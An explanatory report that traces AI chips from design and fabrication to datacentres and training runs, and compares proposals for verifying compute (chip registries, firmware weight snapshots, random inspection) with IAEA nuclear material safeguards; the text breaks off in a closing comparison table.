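# Safeguards across the AI supply chain, from chip fabrication to deployment

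## The stages of AI production, from chip design to deployment

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) runs on specialised chips that very few companies can make. Governments and researchers have therefore begun to ask whether outsiders could track these chips as international inspectors track uranium and plutonium, from the mine to the reactor. A safeguard is a measure that lets an outside party confirm that a controlled item is where its holder declared it to be and that the holder uses it as declared. Diversion means moving the item to an undeclared place or putting it to an undeclared use. Staged safeguards are different checks at successive steps of production, so that a later check can catch a diversion that an earlier one missed.

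Some analysts think states could safeguard AI chips much as they safeguard nuclear material, since few plants make the chips and every chip is a physical object. Others think military and civilian AI are too alike for this to work, because an inspector could not tell a permitted use from a forbidden one. Still others would rely on national export controls, under which each government decides which foreign buyers its own companies may supply. Much of the disagreement is about what an outsider could check at each stage of production and what that check would prove.

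Nvidia's B300 is a convenient chip to follow through those stages. It is an AI chip, a datacentre processor for training and running AI models. In *Methodology*, the technical notes to its dataset on chip components, the research institute Epoch AI estimates that the B300 made up 63 per cent of Nvidia's unit sales in the last quarter of 2025.

### From a design file to a silicon wafer

Nvidia's engineers designed the B300 chip as a layout of circuits and sent the file to a manufacturer, since Nvidia has no chip plant of its own. Few companies design AI chips on a large scale. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of shipments in the last quarter of 2025, attributes about 65.5 per cent of the computing capacity to Nvidia and most of the remainder to Google, with AMD, Amazon and China's Huawei far behind. The chart measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s (an older Nvidia chip) needed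 to match a given chip's peak speed.

The design also determines the chip's maximum speed. US export rules measure this as total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations the chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 8,000, and so does one that performs 500 trillion on 16-bit numbers. An outsider with only the design file could work out the chip's TPP, but not how many of the chips exist.

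To turn the layout into circuits, a manufacturer needs lithography machines, which use light to print patterns onto silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, as International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026) notes. ASML sold 17 of them in the third quarter of 2026 for €4.1 billion, roughly €240 million each. It plans to make about 65 of its standard EUV model in 2026, up from 44 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

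EUV machines are easy to count because they are expensive and few. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* gives the current model's speed as 230 wafers an hour, so a count of the machines gives a rough ceiling on the world's output of advanced chips. The count doesn't show how many of those chips are for AI, because the machines' users include makers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, as well as makers of advanced processors. The ceiling is also incomplete, since Huawei ships AI chips although export restrictions keep EUV machines out of China.

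The machines are in fabs, the plants that make chips on silicon wafers. A wafer is a thin disc, 300 millimetres across for advanced chips, on which the fab builds many copies of the same circuit. The fab then cuts the wafer into dies, each holding one copy, and the share of dies that pass their tests is called the yield. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, has about 90 per cent of the world's advanced capacity. The B300's dies are made with a version of TSMC's five-nanometre process, a generation of manufacturing technology. Probably only two or three plants support this process, according to the notes to a draft AI treaty on the companion website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superhuman AI.

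An inspector could easily find those plants, but most of the wafers inside them are not for AI chips. According to two estimates by Epoch AI, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took only 10 to 12 per cent of advanced wafers in 2025. Apple alone probably took more of the newest, three-nanometre wafers than all four combined.

Yield, the share of dies that work, makes the count even less certain. At advanced fabs it is typically between 50 and 85 per cent, and it falls as dies get larger. A wafer with room for 60 dies (an illustrative figure) could therefore produce anywhere from 30 to 51 working ones. Someone who knew only how many wafers the fab had processed could not tell whether the 21 dies in between had failed testing or been secretly diverted. Neither TSMC nor the designers publish yields for particular chips, so Epoch AI has to estimate them.

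### Memory, packaging and the finished chip

To be useful for AI, a processor die must read and write data very fast, so it depends on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies placed right beside the processor. Three companies supply HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of it, more than double the 141 gigabytes on the previous generation's H200. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 memory accounted for 63 per cent of what the four American designers spent on chip components, compared with 13 or 14 per cent for processor dies. All three suppliers had in effect sold out by May 2026, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) forecast that the shortage would last through 2027.

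Advanced packaging joins the processor dies and the memory into one finished chip. TSMC's method, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), places the dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with wiring dense enough to carry data between them at the necessary speed. In much of the chip industry, outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies (OSATs) package and test chips that other firms have made. But *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) says that for leading AI chips there is currently no alternative to TSMC at comparable scale or yield. TSMC does not give a figure for its CoWoS capacity, but industry analysts put it at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and expect 90,000 to 110,000 by the end of 2026.

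At this stage, the same four designers that took about a tenth of the advanced wafers in 2025 took about 90 per cent of the HBM by value, and between 87 and just over 90 per cent of the CoWoS capacity, depending on the Epoch AI estimate used. Most of what an inspector would see in a CoWoS plant is therefore AI-specific, meaning recognisable as made for AI and not for other computing. An inspector could also recognise the chips themselves. The treaty notes on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies list two features that distinguish a current AI chip from a phone chip, its large HBM capacity and its specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, but add that designs will change.

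Packaging has losses of its own. In the mature version of CoWoS, 95 to 99 per cent of packages survive; the B300 uses a newer version that does somewhat worse. When a package fails, the plant scraps the die and the memory along with it. The number of finished chips from a batch is therefore

wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per chip.

Suppose a plant processes 1,000 wafers with 60 dies each, 70 per cent of the dies are good, each chip needs two dies, and 97 per cent of chips survive packaging. The plant should then produce 20,370 chips. If the true die yield were 71 per cent, it would produce 291 more. Only the plant knows the true yield, so it could report 70 per cent and hide those 291 chips unless the inspector also saw the scrap.

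### From the factory to the datacentre

Testing and cutting up the wafers takes one to four weeks, and packaging, final assembly and final tests take about eight more. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta then mount the finished chips on circuit boards, build the boards into servers and racks, and ship these to a buyer or reseller. Many firms assemble servers, so this stage is much less concentrated than the earlier ones, and the work requires no machine as rare as ASML's.

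After this point, chips can also sit in storage for a long time. Nvidia had around 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers once Washington permitted the sale, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites. A gap between the factory's records and the customers' records may therefore be due to smuggling or just unsold stock. An outsider could prove that a particular chip had reached a customer by matching its serial number at both ends, but this would not show that the chip stayed there. Checking that would be laborious with 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, the figure that Koopmanschap and Barten use.

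Most of the chips go to a handful of owners, which helps with safeguards. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute (computing power) at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024.

Companies often use AI chips they don't own. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the leading AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. In December 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic about 1.2 million, though each figure is uncertain by several hundred thousand either way. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

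An inspector could confirm a datacentre owner's inventory by counting the chips, but could not tell from the count who was renting them or what they were being used for.

### Training, inference and the model file

In the datacentre, the B300 may join thousands of other chips on a training run, in which a model learns from data. The chips process enormous numbers of examples and adjust the model's internal values after each batch, so that its outputs gradually improve. Developers measure the size of a run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to notify the government of runs above 10^26 FLOP. A run of that size would take about 3,200 years on a single chip performing 10^15 FLOP a second, or 116 days on ten thousand such chips with no time lost. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial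 Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes large-scale training as detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in one place, and a great deal of electricity.

Inference is the use of a trained model to compute an output from an input, such as an answer to a question. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but many answers together take a lot. OpenAI serves around a billion people, and in 2025 it divided its compute about evenly between inference and the combination of research and training, according to Epoch AI; in 2024, research and training had the larger share. The same chips can be used for both training and inference, so their presence in a building does not show which one is happening there.

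Training produces a file of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has the file can run the model. The products of earlier stages, such as machines, wafers, memory stacks, chips and racks, are physical objects that an inspector can count. Only one party at a time can have a given chip, while any number of parties can have the same weights, and Sastry and colleagues base much of their case for governing hardware on this difference. The file is also small compared with the effort that went into it. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive or in the combined memory of four B300s.

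The chip's design and the model's weights are both files, but a thief would need TSMC, or a very similar manufacturer, to make use of the design and only a server to use the weights. Material accountancy, which compares what entered a site, what left and what remains, would not detect the theft of the weights, because copying them leaves the original in place.

Hardware still limits what a thief can do with a stolen model. Serving it to a billion people takes so many chips that a count of the chips in datacentres could detect the operation. A copy that runs on one rack for a few users is harder to detect this way. Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on compute, accept that such controls will work less well on small deployments, especially once the weights are in circulation.

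## How nuclear material is safeguarded from mine to reactor

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, apply material accountancy to uranium and plutonium. Their authority comes mainly from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970. States that join the treaty without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and accept safeguards on all the uranium, thorium and plutonium in their peaceful nuclear activities. Under the IAEA's model for safeguards agreements, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, the only purpose of the safeguards is to verify that none of this material goes into nuclear explosives. Other military uses are not forbidden, so a state may take uranium out of safeguards to fuel a submarine if it first makes an arrangement with the IAEA.

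### From ore to spent fuel

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction most easily. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. A mine and its processing plant turn the ore into a concentrate called yellowcake. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) explains that the full checks do not apply at this stage. The state reports its imports and exports of concentrate, and if it has accepted the Additional Protocol, a wider 1997 agreement, it also gives information about its mines.

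Full checks begin at the conversion plant, once the uranium is pure enough to be enriched or made into fuel. The plant turns uranium concentrate into uranium hexafluoride for enrichment or uranium dioxide for fuel. From this point on, operators record every batch that arrives or leaves, and inspectors weigh and sample the material to check those records.

An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, usually by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in centrifuges. Uranium with less than 20 per cent uranium-235 is low-enriched (LEU), and uranium with 20 per cent or more is highly enriched (HEU). An operator could use a plant built for reactor fuel to make HEU, so inspectors check for enrichment above the declared level as well as for missing uranium. At centrifuge plants that declare 5 per cent or less, inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, under rules that protect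 the design of the machines.

At the fuel fabrication plant, workers press uranium dioxide into pellets, load them into rods and join the rods into fuel assemblies. Inspectors have to measure gas, powder and loose pellets, which the IAEA calls bulk material, but they can count finished assemblies. An operator could hide a shortage by borrowing material from another plant during an inspection, so inspectors arrive on random dates and compare what they find with operating data the plant has already submitted.

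Inspectors also count fuel assemblies at most reactors. Some of the uranium-238 in the fuel captures neutrons and becomes plutonium, which can also be used in weapons. Spent fuel is so radioactive that it glows blue under water, so an inspector above the storage pool can use a viewing device to tell real assemblies from dummies. At research reactors, the IAEA also measures the temperature and flow of the coolant to work out how much power the reactor has produced. An unexpected result may mean that the operator has been secretly irradiating extra uranium to make plutonium.

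A reprocessing plant separates plutonium from spent fuel, whose radiation makes the plutonium hard to handle. Once separated, the plutonium needs only chemical processing and metalworking to become part of a weapon. The IAEA may inspect continuously at plants that handle large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

### Significant quantities and timeliness goals

Checks tighten along this chain because the material needs less and less work to become a weapon. The IAEA calls plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU) direct-use material because neither needs further enrichment or time in a reactor. It uses two numbers to express how this material differs from other nuclear material. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. A timeliness goal is the target time for detecting a diversion.

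The table takes its significant quantities and manufacturing times from the IAEA's 2022 glossary and its timeliness goals from the 2001 edition. The manufacturing times are for a state that already has the plants it needs and has tested every step.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal weapon parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or HEU, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
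| Plutonium or HEU, in unirradiated compounds | The same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| LEU and natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For uranium, the quantity is the mass of uranium-235 in the material. At 90 per cent enrichment, about 28 kg of uranium contains the necessary 25 kg. At 4 per cent, it takes 1,875 kg to reach the 75 kg limit for LEU.

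A state with everything prepared could turn stolen plutonium metal into weapon parts in ten days or less, which is much shorter than the one-month goal, although it would still have to transport the metal and assemble the weapon. Once the IAEA has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, the goals no longer apply and the agency may allow itself more time.

The IAEA also bases inspection frequency on the amount and type of nuclear material a plant handles, which it measures in "effective kilograms". A kilogram of plutonium counts as one. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the IAEA multiplies the weight by the square of the enrichment, so a tonne at 4 per cent counts as 1.6 effective kilograms and a tonne at 90 per cent as 810. If neither a plant's stock nor its annual throughput exceeds five effective kilograms, it gets at most one routine inspection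 a year.

### Material unaccounted for

To find out whether anything is missing, operators divide their plants into accounting areas. For each area they keep a running record, and they periodically measure everything that is there. The difference between the record and the measurement is the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose an area starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 950 kg. It should then hold 450 kg. If the operator finds 447 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg.

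In a store of numbered fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and any other result needs investigating. In a plant that handles bulk material, it is almost never zero, because scales and chemical analyses have errors and some material sticks to pipes and filters. Inspectors therefore compare MUF with its standard error, the typical discrepancy expected from measurement error alone. If the standard error in the example is 2 kg, a MUF of 3 kg is unremarkable, but 8 kg is four standard errors and very unlikely to result from measurement error alone.

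A dishonest operator has a choice here. He can take material and let the loss appear in the accounts, hoping that it will pass for measurement error. Or he can leave the accounts as they are, so that some containers hold less than their labels state, in which case an inspector has to measure the containers to find out. Measuring all of them would take too long, so the IAEA uses a formula for the number to test:

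n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)),

where N is the number of containers, β the acceptable chance of missing the diversion, and D the smallest number of containers the operator must empty to get a significant quantity. With 100 cans holding 2 kg of plutonium each, he must empty four. To have a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of those, inspectors must test 44 cans; for a 20 per cent chance, six are enough. If he takes a little from every can instead, they will certainly pick a short one, but need a much more precise instrument to notice.

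Another check compares what one plant ships with what the next receives. If one plant reports shipping 100 kg and the next measures 95 kg on arrival, the 5 kg difference needs an explanation, even if each plant's own accounts balance.

### When a 1 per cent error is ten bombs' worth

At a large enough plant, ordinary measurement error can exceed a significant quantity. The IAEA expects a standard error of 0.2 per cent in an enrichment plant's material accounts, and 1 per cent in those of a plant that reprocesses plutonium. Greenpeace's *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* (2002) put the planned output of the Rokkasho reprocessing plant, in northern Japan, at up to 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. One per cent of that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

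With one balance a year and normally distributed errors, inspectors who accepted a false alarm in one year out of twenty would have to set the threshold at about 132 kg. An operator who took 8 kg would exceed it about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for an honest operator. Inspectors would have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a diversion only if it reached about 234 kg, which is 29 significant quantities. Greenpeace, which campaigned against the plant, likewise warned that tens of kilograms could disappear each year without detection.

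More frequent balances make a sudden theft easier to detect. If Rokkasho calculated a balance every month, each would cover about 667 kg, with a standard error of 6.7 kg if errors in measuring stocks are ignored. The chance of noticing 8 kg taken in a single month would rise to about one in three, but there would be twelve chances of a false alarm each year instead of one. The same 8 kg taken over a year, at two-thirds of a kilogram a month, would be much harder to detect. Repeating a measurement averages out random errors but doesn't correct an instrument that always reads slightly high. A chip plant with an uncertain yield has a similar problem, though its dies are separate objects that can be counted.

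Japan's older reprocessing plant, at Tokai, had a real discrepancy of this size. In January 2003 government scientists said that the plant had recorded extracting 6.9 tonnes of plutonium since 1977, 206 kg less than it should have. In April the government blamed a computational error and cut the figure to 59 kg, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). That is still more than seven significant quantities, but less than 1 per cent of the plutonium involved. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the IAEA agreed past measurements had been wrong but remained confident that nobody had diverted any material. The agency expected the corrected amounts to match its own independent data.

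Missing plutonium may also still be in the building. About 70 kg of it turned up at Tokai in 1994, as dust inside 17 sealed glove boxes on a fuel production line, according to the campaign newsletter Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994). A spokesman admitted that the operator had never expected so much to stick there.

How serious this is depends on the purpose of the detection goals. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded* revisits the argument of Miller, an earlier critic, who thought it reasonable to require effective safeguards to meet those goals. He argued that the system's credibility depended on this requirement, and that it would push states to keep accounts strict enough to deter thieves within their own borders. By that standard, an annual balance at a plant the size of Rokkasho fails badly. The IAEA has always regarded accountancy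 as its most important measure, but it also uses others.

### Seals, cameras and building plans

Inspectors seal containers they have measured, and if a seal shows that nobody has opened the container since, they don't need to measure it again. Some seals are numbered devices with a wire loop, and others send a signal through a fibre-optic cable and record each time the loop opens. At a power reactor that runs for 18 months between refuellings, a seal on the core can replace a count of the fuel inside. Cameras record storage pools and doorways while the inspectors are away, and in some states the cameras transmit their data to the IAEA.

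If a seal breaks or the recording has a gap, inspectors have to measure the material again. Neither proves that anyone has taken anything, since seals also break by accident. Remeasuring is usually possible at a reactor or storage facility, but in the pipework of a reprocessing plant it may reintroduce the measurement errors the seal was meant to avoid.

Inspectors also can't put seals or cameras on a door they don't know about. A state must therefore give the IAEA preliminary information on a new plant as soon as it decides to build one, and later provide details of the layout and of how material will move through it. Inspectors compare the finished building with the plans, a process the IAEA calls design information verification. They also use the plans to choose where to take measurements and to list the equipment the plant could not operate without. They may return to check the design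 at any time until the IAEA has confirmed that the plant can no longer handle nuclear material.

### What exporters may sell

Inspectors follow nuclear material, but a state that wants to produce it secretly first needs equipment. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members may supply a state without nuclear weapons with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making weapons-usable material only if that material is under safeguards. A group of exporting states, the Zangger Committee, began to list the relevant items in 1971. Their list is called a trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers the requirement for safeguards.

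A second group, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, has two lists. The first is a trigger list of items such as reactors, reprocessing plants and the specialised equipment inside them. The second covers dual-use items, such as certain precision machine tools, that have ordinary industrial uses but could contribute significantly to a bomb or an unsafeguarded nuclear plant. The exporting government has to judge the buyer and the stated purpose of each dual-use export. The IAEA belongs to neither group.

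Physical measurements set some of the boundaries between nuclear and ordinary goods. Graphite can slow down neutrons in a reactor, but boron impurities absorb them. States with an Additional Protocol must report exports of graphite that is purer than five parts per million of boron equivalent and denser than 1.5 grams per cubic centimetre, both of which a laboratory can check. But the rule applies only to exports above 30 tonnes to one country in a year, and only if the graphite is for use in a reactor, so it still depends partly on the buyer's intentions.

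### Iraq, North Korea and the Additional Protocol

In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and the IAEA had been inspecting the material Iraq declared. On routine visits, inspectors could go only to agreed points in declared plants, so they could confirm that the declared uranium was in place but learned nothing about undeclared buildings.

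In North Korea, by contrast, measurements did reveal a problem. In 1992 the plutonium it declared did not match what the IAEA inferred from its own samples. The IAEA asked for a special inspection of two further sites the following year, and North Korea refused. The IAEA later cited both cases as proof that effective verification must also cover undeclared material and activities.

The IAEA responded in 1993 with Programme 93+2, which aimed to check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. The IAEA could introduce some of the measures under its existing agreements, including wiping surfaces for traces of nuclear material in places its inspectors already visited, but others needed new legal authority. The Director General put a draft protocol to the IAEA's board in December 1995, and the board approved the final version, the Model Additional Protocol, in May 1997.

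According to IAEA's *Strengthening measures*, the protocol widened a state's declarations to cover its whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to nuclear waste, and every building at a nuclear site. The state also declares fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. A checklist from DAE Myanmar (2018), Myanmar's atomic energy department, includes the production of rotor tubes for centrifuges, which a state would have to make or buy before it could enrich anything. The first declaration is due within 180 days, followed by annual updates and quarterly reports on exports of specialised equipment, according to NNSA's *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2020), a guide from the US agency responsible for nuclear security.

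Inspectors can visit these places too. They usually give at least 24 hours' notice, but may give as little as two hours when they are already inspecting the site, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021). The wider declarations are useful even without a visit. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, the US government's article-by-article analysis of the protocol, describes their main benefit as allowing the IAEA to compare them with information from other sources, including other states. A government with a secret programme therefore has to keep much more information consistent.

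States can still decline the protocol. The IAEA counted 136 states with one in force in about 2021, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements. Some safeguards agreements are also much narrower. In India, Israel and Pakistan, they cover only specified items, and in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states they cover facilities that the IAEA selects from a list offered by the government. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA's conclusions for 2024 on these eight countries covered only the material and facilities under safeguards, not the rest of their nuclear activities.

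### Evaluating the state as a whole

With more information about each country, the IAEA could stop treating every plant of a given type the same way. Its analysts now work out the technically plausible ways a particular state could obtain one significant quantity of nuclear material. For example, the state could divert declared spent fuel, reprocess it secretly at a declared plant and turn the plutonium into metal at a hidden site. The analysts look for the steps that inspectors could detect and concentrate their effort there, without judging whether the state wants to take them.

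The IAEA also considers what kind of agreement the state has, how good its accounting is and how well it has cooperated. If it finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity in a state with the Additional Protocol, it can conclude that all the nuclear material there remains in peaceful use. It first drew this conclusion about a state in 1999. The IAEA may then carry out fewer checks at some plants in such a state.

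This is a sensible way to use a limited number of inspectors, but it makes the checks at declared plants depend on a judgement about hidden ones. If that judgement is wrong, the IAEA may have relaxed its inspections in the country where it needed them most. The IAEA told its board in 2014 that the approach gave it no new rights, so a state without the protocol can still keep inspectors out of many places they would like to see.

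### Enrichment levels and traces

Nuclear inspectors have a great advantage because they can measure the material itself. Uranium enriched to 4 per cent can look exactly like uranium enriched to 90 per cent, but its radiation is different, and a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by mass, can measure the share of uranium-235 directly. Plutonium emits neutrons that detectors can count to estimate how much is in a sealed can. An inspector can therefore check a container's contents against its label without guessing what the owner intends.

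Nuclear material also leaves traces, which inspectors look for through environmental sampling. They wipe equipment and walls with very clean cotton cloths, and laboratories search the cloths for particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across and can measure the isotopes in a single particle. If a plant declares 5 per cent enrichment but has particles at 60 per cent on its walls, its operator has to explain them, even if the uranium they came from was removed long ago. The particles may have an innocent source, such as dust carried in from elsewhere. To avoid carrying in particles themselves, inspectors work in pairs with kits assembled in a clean room, and may have their own hands and clothes wiped before they enter.

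Sampling works best when inspectors already know which building to visit. The Additional Protocol also allows sampling over wide areas, but only once the IAEA's board has approved the method. Sampling can't detect new centrifuges that have never held uranium, because they have left no particles. Until uranium gas is fed in, the IAEA has to rely on the state's declarations about what it makes and buys, and on what other governments tell it.

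## The case for safeguarding AI chips as nuclear material is safeguarded

A new AI chip, like a centrifuge that has never held uranium, carries no traces for an inspector to find. Advocates of chip safeguards think this matters less for chips than for centrifuges, because so few plants make chips that inspectors could record every chip before it left the factory.

They also think chips are the only ingredient of AI that outsiders can realistically track. Developers build a model from data, algorithms and computing power. Copying a chip requires a fab, but anyone can copy data or an algorithm at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues point out that the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

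### Four properties of computing power

Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that its supply chain is unusually concentrated.

Large AI datacentres are detectable because of their size and electricity use. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and by one estimate only about 140 datacentres in the world had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. A state could still hide one underground or inside another industrial building.

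Computing power is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Even a hacker who breaks into a datacentre can use its chips only until the owner notices.

Computing power is quantifiable because chips have known speeds, so an inspector who counts the chips in a building can calculate the largest training run they could complete in a given time.

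The concentrated supply chain may give chip inspectors an advantage over nuclear ones. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making AI chips depend on a single company. Controls could also leave most of the electronics industry unaffected. Sastry and colleagues estimate that datacentre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips.

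### Chips as centrifuges

The comparison between chips and uranium is inexact, as Sastry and colleagues accept. Chips process data as centrifuges process uranium, so a chip is more like a centrifuge than uranium, and a datacentre is more like an enrichment plant. The trained model corresponds to the enriched uranium.

Nuclear inspectors can check an enrichment plant by measuring its output. AI chips are harder to check this way because they emit no radiation that would reveal what they have computed, and the model they produce is a file. Smuggled chips are also harder to detect at a port than nuclear material because they are not radioactive.

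Stolen model weights are more useful to a thief than stolen bomb designs. A state with the designs still needs uranium or plutonium and, as several have found, a lot of practical skill. Someone with the weights and a moderate knowledge of machine learning can skip the training run. Sastry and colleagues therefore want controls in place before powerful models become widely available.

Chips are easier to safeguard than uranium in one respect. Each chip can have its own serial number, so a datacentre's accounts should balance exactly, as they do for fuel assemblies. If the operator declares 100,000 chips and inspectors find 99,990, ten are missing.

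### Nuclear methods at each stage

Some of the evidence that such accounts can work comes from the nuclear record. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no case in which a state had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under comprehensive safeguards. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned such diversions but never attempted them. However, an undetected diversion would not appear in this record, and the safeguards system repeatedly failed to detect secret plants.

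Baker then imagines a treaty that requires states to give every advanced AI chip a unique number and certain design features, report where the chips and the machines that make them are, and keep the chips only at declared sites or in transit between them. He aims to show that inspectors could check compliance mainly with methods that states have already accepted for nuclear weapons and materials. He does not recommend the treaty itself.

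He chooses methods for each stage by asking how a state might cheat there. A state might build a secret fab, for example, but running it would require lithography machines and materials. Equipment makers would therefore report their machines, and inspectors would monitor sales of machines and materials for purchases that no declared fab could explain. Inspectors would also use satellite images to look for the building.

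A declared fab could make more chips than it reported. Baker suggests putting meters on the machines or their power supply, checking the fab's purchases of materials, and continuously monitoring its gates for undeclared shipments, a method from the US–Soviet missile treaties. The fab could also put an extra machine in a secret room, so inspectors would compare the building with its plans, as they do at nuclear plants.

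At datacentres and storage sites, inspectors would choose serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. An operator who had diverted one might claim to have just shipped it elsewhere. To prevent this, the treaty could require each site to hold chips for a minimum period before sending them on. An operator might also move undeclared chips from room to room ahead of the inspectors, so inspectors would have to watch the exits. Lorries carrying chips would have cameras and GPS devices. Inspectors would also attend the destruction of old chips, unless the treaty required owners to store them until they were obsolete.

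All this might cost no more than nuclear safeguards, relative to the size of the world economy. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, when the world had somewhere between 100 and 1,000 large datacentres, not all of which had AI chips. Baker also considers a world with 2.5 billion AI chips, in which a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 of them. Inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting such a violation. He estimates that IAEA inspectors already examine about 140,000 items a year when they check inventories. He warns that these calculations are extremely rough.

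### From the fab to the training run

Counting chips does not show what they have computed. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system meant to link each chip to the training runs it took part in. (Chinchilla is a language model that the AI company DeepMind trained in 2022.)

The system starts at the fab, where monitors count what it produces. From there, each wafer, die and chip has a holder who is responsible if it goes missing. When the finished chip reaches its owner, its number goes into a directory under the owner's name.

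The owner then has to run the chip with firmware, or built-in software, that occasionally copies any model weights in its memory. The timing is random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in false weights beforehand. The firmware also records a hash of each copy, a short code calculated from its data. In practice, no other data would produce the same code. The owner keeps the copies and a record of each training run's data, settings and intermediate model versions.

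Inspectors pick chips at random from the directory. They check each one for tampering, because an owner with unlimited access to a chip could probably disable its firmware but would struggle to do so without damaging the chip. Then they read the hashes and ask the owner which training run produced the weights. If that run broke the rules, the copy is evidence of it. These copies are an AI chip's closest equivalent to the particles on the walls of an enrichment plant. Shavit leaves open how to prove that the owner's record of the run is genuine.

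Inspectors would need to check only a small sample of chips to have a good chance of detecting a large secret run. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and secretly uses some of them for a run of about 10^25 FLOP. To finish in 30 days, it needs about 3,800 chips, or 3.8 per cent of its stock. If each chip copies its weights once every ten days on average, about 95 per cent of the chips in the run will do so at least once during those 30 days. A randomly chosen chip from the company's stock therefore has a 3.6 per cent chance of holding evidence, and a random sample of 63 chips has a 90 per cent chance of including at least one that does.

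Shavit puts the number at 771 chips over a year. It falls to 60 for a run about 13 times as large, because such a run uses far more of the company's chips. Spreading the work over more months would barely help the company, because it could use fewer chips but inspectors would have more chances to pick one of them.

The guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the legal limit. A copy from early in a forbidden run looks the same as one from a smaller, legal run, so only copies made after the run passes the limit count as evidence. Inspectors who wanted to catch every run above 10^25 FLOP would have to base their plans on a limit of half that.

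Shavit assumed a worldwide total of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Detecting a 10^25 FLOP run among them would take 232,000 checks a year, or about 232 inspectors if each checked 1,000 chips a year. The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier chips, which would require about 470 inspectors if the chips were as fast as Shavit assumed. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, about 47 would be enough.

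The table sets the main checks from Baker and Shavit beside their nearest nuclear equivalents.

| Stage | Nuclear method | AI counterpart | What it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment makers | Export lists and reports on specialised equipment | Reports on chip-making machines and monitoring of sales | Whether declared fabs account for all the machines |
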